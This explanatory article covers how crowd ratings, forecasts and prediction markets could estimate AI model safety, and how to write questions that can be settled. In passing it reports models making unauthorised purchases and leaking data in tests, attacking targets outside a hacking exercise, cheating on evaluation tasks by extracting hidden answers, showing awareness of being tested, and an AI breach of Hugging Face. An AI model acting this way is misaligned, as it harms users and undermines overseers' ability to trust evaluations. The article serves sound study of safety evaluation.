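# Crowd ratings and prediction markets as estimates of AI model safety

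## Who judges a model's safety, and what a crowd could add

A crowd estimate of AI model safety combines many people's judgements into one figure for how a model behaves, or for how it will do in a safety test whose result is not yet known. People may rate answers the model has already given, forecast the test result, or trade contracts whose payout depends on it. Safety behaviour means anything a model does that could cause or prevent harm, such as refusing to help with a weapon, deceiving a user, or deleting files without permission.

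Formal evaluators do most of the judging today. These are developers' own test teams, outside testing organisations and government institutes, which test a model by a stated method and publish an official result. Anyone checking a crowd's accuracy will compare its estimate with such a result.

### What formal evaluators publish

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026 with a system card, a long document in which a developer describes its safety tests and their results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports failure rates, benchmark scores and a risk level, which together cover every common kind of official result.

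A failure rate is the share of test cases in which a model did something it should not have. In one test, OpenAI put Astra into simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software, gave it ambiguous instructions, and counted how often it made an unauthorised purchase, leaked data or caused some other unintended harm. Every task could be completed safely. With a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval, Astra failed in 3.0% of cases and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in 8.0%. Without the policy, Astra's rate was 3.4% and Sol's was 18.8%, so adding the policy to the instructions more than halved Sol's failure rate.

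The choice of test cases matters even more. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, let Astra take the next turn in a simulation, and had an automated monitor grade the severity of its conduct from 0 to 4. Astra drew 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%), against 73 for Sol (0.135%). Astra drew milder flags, at severity 1 or 2, in 13.62% of tasks. Astra's rate of misbehavior could therefore be correctly reported as 0.063%, 3.0% or 13.62%. The 3.0% comes from workplace scenarios that OpenAI designed to elicit misbehavior, while the other two figures come from ordinary coding work and count different levels of severity.

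A benchmark score comes from a fixed set of tasks with fixed marking, which lets people compare one model with another. On HealthBench Professional, a public test of how well and how safely a model serves clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 out of 100. Its raw mark was 68.2. Long answers can pick up marks just by covering more ground, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and 1,185 ÷ 500 × 1.47 comes to about 3.5 points. (OpenAI had first published other values for Astra, and revised them on 22 September because it had misconfigured the test.)

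OpenAI assigns risk levels to its models under its Preparedness Framework. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) explains that the framework also determines what controls OpenAI needs before it develops a model further or releases it. Under the original version of December 2023, a model was rated Low, Medium, High or Critical in each area of risk, and OpenAI could release it only if it rated Medium or Low after accounting for safeguards. A 2025 revision kept High and Critical as the working thresholds. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that, given the right tools, can discover unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-defended systems without a person directing each step.

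OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for both cybersecurity and biology, and Astra was the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released in November 2026. It is also rated Critical in cybersecurity, and High both in biology and chemistry and in AI self-improvement, according to passages from its card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

These levels are less firm than they look. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), while conceding that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. According to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release. Other developers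 use different scales. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model at "CB-1", which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and below "CB-2", which concerns novel ones. There is no way to convert a CB-1 rating into a High rating, or the reverse.

Outsiders also tested Astra, and OpenAI includes their findings in its card. Gray Swan, a start-up that attacks models to find their weaknesses, tried 1,810 indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. It estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and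 in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly.

AISI also found that Astra launched such attacks at significantly higher rates than Sol had, as AFP reported in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than Sol, based on its own tests. Both findings can be right, since the tests put the models in different situations. So a claim that the crowd agreed with the official result has no clear meaning unless it names the evaluator and the test.

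Formal evaluations also use raters, which are people or AI models that judge outputs a model has already produced. At OpenAI, AI raters do much of this work. When people independently checked the factual verdicts of one AI rater used for GPT-5, OpenAI found that they agreed with it 75% of the time and that the AI rater tended to catch more errors than they did. The formal evaluator adds a fixed set of cases and a fixed method.

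### Ratings, forecasts and prices

Users of ChatGPT can flag an answer that contains a factual error. OpenAI collects the flagged conversations, removes identifying details, and checks whether a new model makes the same mistake. Flagging is the simplest form of crowd rating, in which many people each judge an output they have already seen. The flagged conversations provide hard test cases, but they don't directly measure how common errors are, because people don't flag the answers that were right. OpenAI warns against treating error rates on this set as rates in ordinary use.

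A forecast concerns a result that does not exist yet. For example, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Instead of relying on one expert institute, a forecasting poll would have asked, say, fifty people the same question and published their median answer, with no trading involved. We don't know whether that median would have been more accurate.

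In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. For example, a hypothetical contract might pay $1 if OpenAI's next system card gives a workplace failure rate below 3.0%, and nothing otherwise. If the contract trades at 40 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 55% expects to gain 15 cents on each one she buys. Her buying pushes the price up, while someone who believes the chance is 25% sells and pushes it down. The price at which they stop trading can be read as the market's probability of the event. There is little direct evidence on how well such prices work for model safety.

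User ratings, forecasts and market prices draw on different knowledge. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its Zero Energy tests with the model's cyber safeguards switched off (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). A million users rating the public version, with safeguards on, could have judged every answer they saw correctly and still had no idea how the model would do on those tests. A forecaster who had never opened ChatGPT but knew the test set-up and the trend in earlier scores might have had a fair idea. So accurate ratings are no evidence that forecasts will be accurate, and accurate unpaid forecasts are only weak evidence that market prices will be, because opinions backed by more money count for more in a market.

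### Why a crowd might know something the evaluators do not

Formal tests are limited. AISI cautioned that it had tested Astra for only a narrow range of bad behaviours, and Apollo Research, another outside tester, had only three days. Test results are also harder to interpret when a model shows signs of recognising the test. Apollo found that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, voiced awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not much evidence either way. In OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks, the figure for Astra was 9.6%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. People who use a model for their own work see it in thousands of situations that no test team thought of, with fewer cues that might suggest a test. Their experience is a reason to collect ratings, but it helps forecast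 a test result only to the extent that it is relevant to that test.

Crowds can also judge a model quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, and AISI's Zero Energy paper came out two weeks later. Users can start rating a model on the day it is released, and forecasters can start before then.

A crowd of strangers would also be more independent of the developer than its own reviewers or existing outside testers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's safety determinations may go to its Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. All of these people belong to the organisation whose model they are judging. Some outside testers are more independent. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan pays for its public assessments itself and retains editorial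 control.

Unlike ratings, however, forecasts and prices are less independent of the developer than they seem. Suppose forecasters in 2025 had been asked what risk level OpenAI would give GPT-5 at the end of the year. The most accurate would have been those who foresaw the downgrade, whether or not it was justified. A forecast of a developer's verdict depends on the developer's judgement, and the only way to avoid this is to ask about someone else's test.

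### When pooling works, and when it fails

A crowd can help judge a model's safety only if some of its members know something relevant, the members' errors are at least partly independent, and they have a reason to be honest.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic result on how a group's accuracy depends on what its members know. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) describes it in terms of a group whose members each vote between two options and pick the better one with probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2%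 of the time, and a larger group would do even worse.

Averages work in a similar way. Let 100 raters each estimate a model's safety on a scale of 0 to 100, and let a typical rater miss the truth by 10 points. If the misses are unrelated, the high ones and the low ones largely cancel, and the typical error of the average shrinks by the square root of the number of raters: 10 ÷ √100 = 1 point, a tenfold improvement. Now suppose that all of them have also read the same flattering press coverage and rate the model 5 points too high on top of their private errors. Averaging does nothing to those 5 points. With a shared bias *b*, a private error of typical size *s* and *n* raters, the expected squared error of the average is

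*b*² + *s*²/*n*

which here is 25 + 1, for a typical error of about 5.1 points. Ten thousand raters would bring it down to 5.0.

In most real crowds, raters' errors are partly correlated. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is just 0.1, the average of a hundred raters is only about as accurate as the average of nine independent ones, and adding more raters can never make it more accurate than the average of ten. This is a concern for anyone who plans to use AI raters, since a hundred runs of one grader are likely to miss the same problems.

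A majority can be wrong even when every member reasons correctly. McCoy and Prelec give an example with two possible states of the world, which is easy to apply to a model that is either safe or unsafe. Suppose 80% of users would see only good conduct from a safe model, and 70% would see only good conduct from an unsafe one. Someone who starts from even odds and has seen only good conduct should put the chance that the model is safe at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7), or 53%, and so votes "safe". If the model is in fact unsafe, 70% of users still vote "safe" and outvote the 30% who saw bad conduct, and adding voters only makes the wrong answer look better supported.

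Rare failures make this worse. At the rates from OpenAI's coding replay, a user who gives the model 100 tasks has about a 6% chance of seeing at least one severity-3 action with Astra and about a 13% chance with Sol. (This assumes that her tasks resemble those of OpenAI's staff and that failures occur at random.) If each model's users voted on whether it behaves badly, a large majority of both groups would honestly vote no. Measuring the share of users who have seen something serious would reveal the difference between the models. So the method of combining answers can matter more than the number of respondents.

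Raters may have little incentive to be honest. A rater on a flat fee earns the same for a careless answer as for a careful one, and an employee or shareholder may want a particular answer. Traders lose money when they are wrong, which is much of the argument for markets, but they may also stand to gain or lose money elsewhere depending on what people believe.

### Calibration and the Brier score

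Forecasts and market prices are probabilities, so a single outcome can't show whether they were right. A 70% forecast is compatible with the event happening or not happening. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she states.

The Brier score grades each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Her overall score is the average over all her questions, and lower is better. Saying 50% every time always scores 0.25 and requires no knowledge of the case. This makes it a useful naive rule for comparison, and a crowd adds something only if it scores below 0.25.

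Calibration alone is a weak test because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without telling one case from another. If seven of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Another who gave 90% to the seven that happened and 10% to the three that didn't is underconfident but scores 0.01. Ratings need a different measure. If a crowd of raters produces a failure rate, the natural check is how far it is from the official rate on the same kind of case.

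The result of a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance that some model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy would have received a Brier score of 0.81 when one did, close to the worst possible score of 1. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get that score on about one in ten of her 10% forecasts.

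## Choosing a question and the result that will settle it

Forecasters and traders need a question that somebody can settle later. "Is this model safe?" doesn't qualify, because people disagree about what "safe" means and no publication will ever give the answer. The usual fix is to ask about a particular published result, and to write down in advance how it will settle the question as yes, no, a number or void. Forecasters call this settling "resolution". (Ratings don't need this step.)

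For model safety, a question writer can choose among four kinds of result:

| Target | What it measures | Who controls it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's declared risk level | What the developer thinks the model could do | The developer | The developer changes the scale, or declares a level as a precaution |
| Outside evaluator's score | Performance on one set of tasks | The evaluator, often with access that the developer grants | Several numbers are defensible, or none appears |
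| Count of incidents | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | Reporters, database editors and whoever settles the question | People disagree about what counts and what caused it |
| Panel's verdict | The opinions of chosen experts | Whoever picks the panel and the grading scale | The panel grades something other than the model |

### A developer's declared risk level

A declared level is convenient because it is a single word that the developer publishes with each major release, but it mostly describes capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts deception, along with other ways of undermining safeguards, in a "research category" that has no levels. So nobody can usefully ask what level OpenAI will declare for deception.

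Outsiders can't check some of the thresholds either. For example, only OpenAI could measure whether a model is High in AI self-improvement. The model has to help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

The developer can also change the scale while a question is open. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a forecasting poll of 421 people that the website AI Digest ran from November 2024 to January 2025. Four of the questions were about whether OpenAI would report certain risk levels by the end of 2025, one for each category in the company's 2023 framework: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN).

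OpenAI replaced that framework on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept three categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and cut the levels to High and Critical. It removed persuasion, which OpenAI would instead handle through its written rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. That voided the persuasion question, so no forecast on it could be judged right or wrong.

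The cybersecurity and autonomy questions could be resolved only because of lucky timing. Both were about reaching Medium, and OpenAI gave that level to its Deep Research tool in cybersecurity and to its o3-mini model in autonomy before it revised the framework. If OpenAI had revised the framework first, the Medium level would no longer have existed, and "model autonomy" would have been split into three categories.

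The CBRN question asked about reaching High. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to settle it as ambiguous, because OpenAI now tracked biology and chemistry together and had moved nuclear and radiological threats to a research category. After the year ended, the organisers settled it as yes. Epoch AI, a research institute that wrote up the results with them, explains that GPT-5.2 seemed to have met the old definition.

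That decision is defensible. Under the 2023 definition, a model was High if it helped an expert develop a novel threat, or if it gave someone with basic training enough help to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI kept something close to the second test for High in biology and chemistry, and moved the first to Critical. A model that helps novices make a known biological weapon would probably be High under both definitions. Still, the organisers had to work this out after collecting the forecasts, and anyone who read their May post would have expected them to void the question.

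The forecasting site Metaculus posed the same question in *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), with resolution due on 1 January 2026. In July 2026 the question still showed a 10% forecast and no resolution, although Metaculus had resolved the matching cybersecurity question as yes. The phrase "as of December 31st" is also ambiguous, because it can mean "at any time up to that day" or "on that day". The two readings can give different answers if a level falls before the deadline, and OpenAI's downgrade of GPT-5 in autumn 2025 shows that levels can fall.

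Even the starting levels were unclear. Binksmith and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's o1-preview model had scored Medium in cybersecurity, which would make a question about reaching Medium pointless. Epoch AI gives the starting level as Low, which fits the question.

A question can also resolve yes because of caution alone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution when it launched in July 2025. OpenAI later did the same with GPT-5. A question settled by the ChatGPT agent launch would record a policy choice, so a forecaster who understood very well what the model could do in a laboratory might still have lost by answering no.

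A question's wording determines whether a system "treated as High" counts as High. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) asked when OpenAI would first report that a system "has achieved" High in biology and chemistry. In October 2025, three months after the launch of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High, the forecast was still April 2026. Only one person had forecast, so this is not evidence about crowds, but that person seems to have read "has achieved" as excluding systems only treated as High, which is reasonable.

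OpenAI used at least three wordings to describe its models' risk levels in 2026. In July, it said in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it was "treating" Sol and two smaller models as High in cybersecurity. In August, it said that it could not rule out Critical for Astra but had not classified it as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* that it believed Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. A question that closed on 31 August and asked whether OpenAI would "flag" Astra as Critical would have led to a dispute over how to resolve it.

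Question writers can expect more changes like these. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is revising the framework again. Anthropic's labels have also changed. *AI and Biological Risk*, an analysis of how developers test for biological danger, lists them as CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, while Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 uses CB-1 and CB-2. Some versions of a model may get no level. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the 2025 revision no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions trained further for a particular use (Fortune, 2025).

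### An outside evaluator's score

An outside evaluator doesn't have to accept the developer's verdict, but its own choices of method can still change the answer completely. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

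By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task rules out. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
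| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these three estimates a robust measurement. Suppose traders held contracts on whether METR would report a time horizon above 24 hours. The contracts would resolve to no under the standard method and to yes under either alternative. A trader facing a loss could also argue that the contracts should be voided because METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. A rule that specified the standard method's central estimate would have prevented the dispute, but it would have settled the contracts on an estimate whose confidence interval includes 24 hours.

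A time horizon is also a measure of capability, and METR says its tests of Sol focused on capability rather than alignment. The cheating is better evidence of safety behaviour, so someone who wanted to know whether Sol stays within its instructions would have done better to ask about METR's cheating rate. The question would have needed to fix the prompts and task instructions in advance, because METR believes both can affect the rate.

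OpenAI had some control over this result too. It gave METR access, METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions in response to their review, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A question about an outside evaluation therefore needs a rule for how it resolves if the report is never published.

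Public leaderboards largely avoid the access problem, at least for models that anyone can use. One of them, Spiral-Bench, tests how a model treats a suggestible user in 30 simulated chats, with another AI model playing the user. AI judges score the replies from 0 to 100, adding points for pushing back or calming things down and subtracting them for giving harmful advice or feeding delusions.

Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, has a question titled *Which LLM Maker will hold the top Safety Score for Spiral-Bench*, based on the benchmark's leaderboard on 1 January 2027. Its creator set rules for several awkward cases. A tie goes to "the maker of the model listed first on the leaderboard", and a win by an unlisted company counts as "Other".

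The creator also warns that the scoring method "may be updated before January 1, 2027". The market would then presumably follow whatever the leaderboard showed on the day, so a change of judges could reorder the rankings and a trader who was right about the old method could lose her stake. The current judges are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Kimi K2, whose makers are all contestants. That doesn't prove bias, but it gives the losers a reason to dispute the result. A company could also win with a model that hardly anyone uses.

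The market had one trader and priced Anthropic at 34%, OpenAI at 31% and each of the other seven options at 5%, so these prices don't represent a crowd's opinion.

### A count of incidents

Questions about incidents are closer to what people worry about, but they are much harder to settle. Rob Toews predicted in Forbes that 2025 would bring the first real AI safety incident. He suggested that a model might secretly copy itself to another server or hide its abilities during a test. Manifold had a market on this prediction, *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*, and its creator promised to settle it by "whatever Forbes/Rob Toews say", even if other people disagreed.

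The price on Manifold was 48% in April 2025 and 40% at the end of October. It estimated the probability that a columnist would mark his own prediction as correct. One trader commented that they would gladly bet the price down to 20% if the criteria were stricter and didn't depend on the columnist's own assessment. On that view, about half of a 40% price reflected how the prediction would be judged rather than what would happen with AI.

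The same trader then wrote a stricter question, Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*. It defines a "serious incident" as a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage, not counting test equipment. An incident is attributed to a misaligned agent only if someone has "unambiguously demonstrated" that the system acted maliciously and intentionally. Another user replied, "No way this is going to resolve yes for anything", and suggested asking what the creator would believe or using an existing database of incidents. Traders priced a serious incident from a misaligned agent at 38%, so they either disagreed with this user or hadn't read the definition. Under the stricter criteria, the dispute was mostly about what counts as proof rather than what counts as an incident.

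A similar question for 2026 would have had this problem. That July, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. The breach looks like a cybersecurity incident under almost any definition, but people could argue for years about whether the model acted "maliciously and intentionally", because that depends on its motives.

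Other question writers set a high threshold for damage. One Manifold question about loss of control requires at least $100 million of damage and excludes human misuse and systems operating as designed. It draws on incident databases, court documents, regulatory filings and major news outlets. Using several sources helps if one shuts down, but the writer has to say which source takes priority if they conflict.

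Late clarifications also cause trouble. In Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, an incident counts if an AI largely leads the campaign but not if it merely serves as a tool, and the creator would choose "N/A if it's somewhere in between". In February 2025, after trading had begun, the creator added that a disaster would count if a human ordered it but left the detailed planning to the AI, so anyone who had already bought contracts now held a slightly different bet.

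A plain count also doesn't adjust for how many people use AI. The loss-of-control question cites 149 documented AI safety incidents in 2023 and 233 in 2024, a rise of 56%. If the number of AI users doubled over the same period, incidents per user fell by about 22%. Better reporting could also raise the count without any model behaving worse.

### A panel's verdict

A panel can judge things that no test covers, and it can deliver its verdict on a set date. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes expert grades for AI companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The grades cover six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They use the American school scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a B+ 3.3 and an F 0. Anthropic got the highest overall grade in that edition and led five of the six domains.

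The question "Will Anthropic's overall grade be higher than OpenAI's in the next edition?" would be easy to settle, but the answer would reveal little about any particular model. The institute grades companies, partly on their answers to a questionnaire about topics such as whistleblowing policies, and a company with an excellent whistleblowing policy can still have a model that deletes people's files. The institute also chooses the graders and the domains, and could change either between editions.

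A question writer could instead recruit a panel for one model, name its members in advance and have them vote on a set date. Forecasters would then be predicting the panel's opinions, and readers can easily misread such a forecast. Expecting 30% of the panel to call the model unsafe is different from giving a 30% chance that the model is unsafe, or that a majority will call it unsafe. If forecasters are all confident that the share will be close to 30%, they should put the chance of a majority near zero.

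### Rewriting a vague question

OpenAI's simulated-workplace test could settle the question "Will OpenAI's next flagship model be safer than GPT-6 Astra?" Astra's failure rate on that test was 3.0% with the written approval policy. The test measures behaviour directly and produces a number. OpenAI controls it, which is a drawback, but an outside tester might never repeat its own test on the next model.

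"Below 3.0%" is the obvious threshold, but it is too generous. If each model faced 1,000 independent cases, a true rate of 3.0% would typically vary by √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.54 percentage points, through chance alone. A score of 2.9% would mean nothing. At 1.5% the typical chance error is about 0.38 points, and the error in the difference between the two models is √(0.54² + 0.38²), or about 0.66 points. A fall from 3.0% to 1.5% is more than twice that, so half of Astra's rate is a sensible threshold. The question then becomes:

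> Will OpenAI report a failure rate of 1.5% or lower for its next flagship model in the simulated-workplace test, with the written approval policy, in a system card that it publishes between 1 January and 30 June 2027?

These rules go with it:

- The source is the system card on OpenAI's website, as it stands 30 days after publication. (OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after release.)
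- The model is the first one with a version number above 6.2 that OpenAI releases to paying ChatGPT users. If the card covers several models, the one that costs developers most to use counts. Previews and later updates do not.
- The judge takes the figure as printed, so 1.5% means yes and 1.6% means no. If OpenAI reports several reasoning settings, the highest failure rate counts.
- If OpenAI renames the test or moves it to another category, the question follows the description: simulated workplaces, ambiguous instructions, and unauthorised purchases, leaks or other unintended harm.
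- If OpenAI changes the scenarios and runs GPT-6 Astra on the new ones, the answer is yes if the new model's rate is at most half of Astra's. If it changes them without testing Astra again, the question is void.
- If OpenAI withdraws the test, leaves out the figure or releases no such model in time, the question is void and traders get their money back.
- A named person who holds no contracts settles the question within 14 days of the source date and quotes the passage that decided it.

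Before opening the question, its writer should check how GPT-6.2 Astra did on the same test, because a nearly certain answer isn't worth forecasting.

If a question is void when the test result isn't published, its price can overstate the chance of a good result. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the model will score 1.5% or lower, and that OpenAI would publish any good result but leave out half of the bad ones. The question then has a 60% chance of yes, 20% of no and 20% of void. Traders get their money back if it is void, so the fair price depends only on the other 80% and is 60 ÷ 80, or 75 cents. Reading that price as a 75% chance of a good score would overstate the chance by 15 percentage points. Unpaid forecasters who are graded only on settled questions have the same reason to say 75%.

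Settling a missing figure as "no" would lower the price to 60 cents in this example, but developers also drop tests for innocent reasons. OpenAI said in its ChatGPT agent card that it planned to stop publishing results for an older set of disallowed requests because its recent models handled them almost perfectly. It is better to keep the void rule and open a second question on whether OpenAI will publish the figure. With prices of 80 cents for publication and 75 cents for a good score, the chance of a published good score is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. The chance that no figure appears is 20%, and neither price estimates what that figure would have been.

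## Collecting and combining people's ratings of model outputs

How much people's ratings reveal about a model depends on which outputs they see and the method for combining their answers into a single score.

### Which outputs to rate

The simplest way to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use is to have people rate a random sample of ordinary conversations. Most safety datasets aren't built this way. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected over 2.5 million safety ratings of chatbot conversations from a collection in which people had deliberately tried to provoke the chatbot. For the part of the dataset they describe most fully, they picked 350 conversations, half of them already labelled unsafe. About 33% of the raters' verdicts on these were "unsafe", but that figure doesn't measure how often the chatbot misbehaved with ordinary users.

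Raters who check a random sample spend most of their time on harmless conversations. A common compromise is to sample suspicious conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose an automated filter flags 1% of a model's conversations. Raters check 1,000 of the flagged ones and find 30% unsafe, then check 1,000 of the others and find one unsafe, or 0.1%. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.4%. Pooling the 2,000 conversations without this correction would give 15%. Even the corrected figure is uncertain, because about a quarter of it comes from the one unsafe conversation among the unflagged ones.

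Rare harms are hard to find by any kind of sampling. If a model fails in a share *p* of its conversations, the chance that *n* randomly chosen conversations contain no failure at all is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of finding no failures in *n* randomly chosen conversations falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. So if raters check 30,000 conversations and find nothing, the true rate could still be about 1 in 10,000, since a model with that failure rate would pass the check 5% of the time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had only one conversation a week, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 50,000 failures a week. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million at the same 5% threshold would take 3 million conversations with no failures.

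These figures assume that raters never make mistakes. If raters catch only 60% of failures, 30,000 conversations with no flags are compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 6,000. False alarms distort the estimate even more. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and raters wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations. A sample of 30,000 will then contain about 3 real failures and 300 false alarms, and the crowd's estimate of the failure rate will be about a hundred times too high. Better raters can correct this with fairly little work by reviewing only the 300 or so flagged conversations.

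### What to ask, and how many people to ask

Raters can judge each output separately or pick the better of two. Comparisons are often easier because the rater doesn't have to decide what deserves a 3 out of 5. But the safer of two answers may still be dangerous, so comparisons alone can't produce a failure rate.

The wording of the question also affects the result. Aroyo and colleagues asked raters 16 safety questions about each conversation and counted a rater as calling it unsafe if they answered yes to any of them. A chatbot that promoted a brand could therefore get the same overall rating as one that helped someone cause serious injury.

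Asking people to rate several qualities separately can show problems that a single overall score would hide. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had people rate replies on five qualities, each on a five-point scale. Of the replies that people rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 21% as toxic.

Ratings also depend on whose harm the question is about. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked people how harmful they found an AI-generated image and how harmful they thought others would find it. People gave higher scores on average when estimating others' views, and those scores differed less between men and women and between ethnic groups.

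Most rating projects use three to five raters per item, according to Aroyo and colleagues. If raters make independent mistakes and are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time with three raters and 94% with five. The extra raters are worth paying for if somebody will act on each verdict, for example by blocking the output.

For estimating a model's average score, it is usually better to rate more outputs. Let σₒ be the typical variation between outputs, σᵣ the typical error of a rater, *B* the total number of ratings that the budget allows, and *k* the number of raters per output. The expected squared error of the average is

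(*k*σₒ² + σᵣ²) ÷ *B*

which is smallest when *k* is 1. With 3,000 ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, and both σₒ and σᵣ equal to 20 points, five raters on each of 600 outputs give a typical error of 0.89 points. One rater on each of 3,000 outputs gives 0.52 points. This assumes that the errors are unrelated, so the work has to be spread over many people. Some outputs still need several raters, because otherwise nobody can tell how reliable the raters are.

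### Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model

Under majority vote, an output counts as unsafe if more than half of its raters say so. Every vote has the same weight, even if the rater wasn't paying attention. Aroyo and colleagues dealt with the worst cases by removing 19 of their 123 raters, some of whom had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. But that only sorts raters into good and bad, and a cautious rater, for example, may catch nearly every unsafe output while also flagging many safe ones.

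The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more flexible method in 1979. The Dawid–Skene model estimates each rater's error rates and the true labels together, without an answer key. In the simplest version, every output is either safe or unsafe, and a share π of them are unsafe. Each rater catches a share *a* of the unsafe outputs and correctly passes a share *b* of the safe ones. The odds that a particular output is unsafe start at π ÷ (1 − π), and each rater's verdict multiplies them:

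- A rater who says "unsafe" multiplies the odds by *a* ÷ (1 − *b*).
- A rater who says "safe" multiplies them by (1 − *a*) ÷ *b*.

Suppose 10% of outputs are unsafe and three people rate one output. Rater A is right 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe outputs. Raters B and C each correctly label 60% of unsafe outputs and 80% of safe ones. A says "unsafe", while B and C say "safe".

| Information | Effect on the odds | Odds so far | Chance that the output is unsafe |
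|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of outputs are unsafe | 0.1 ÷ 0.9 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| A says "unsafe" | × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| B says "safe" | × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = ½ | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| C says "safe" | × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = ½ | 1 to 4 | 20% |

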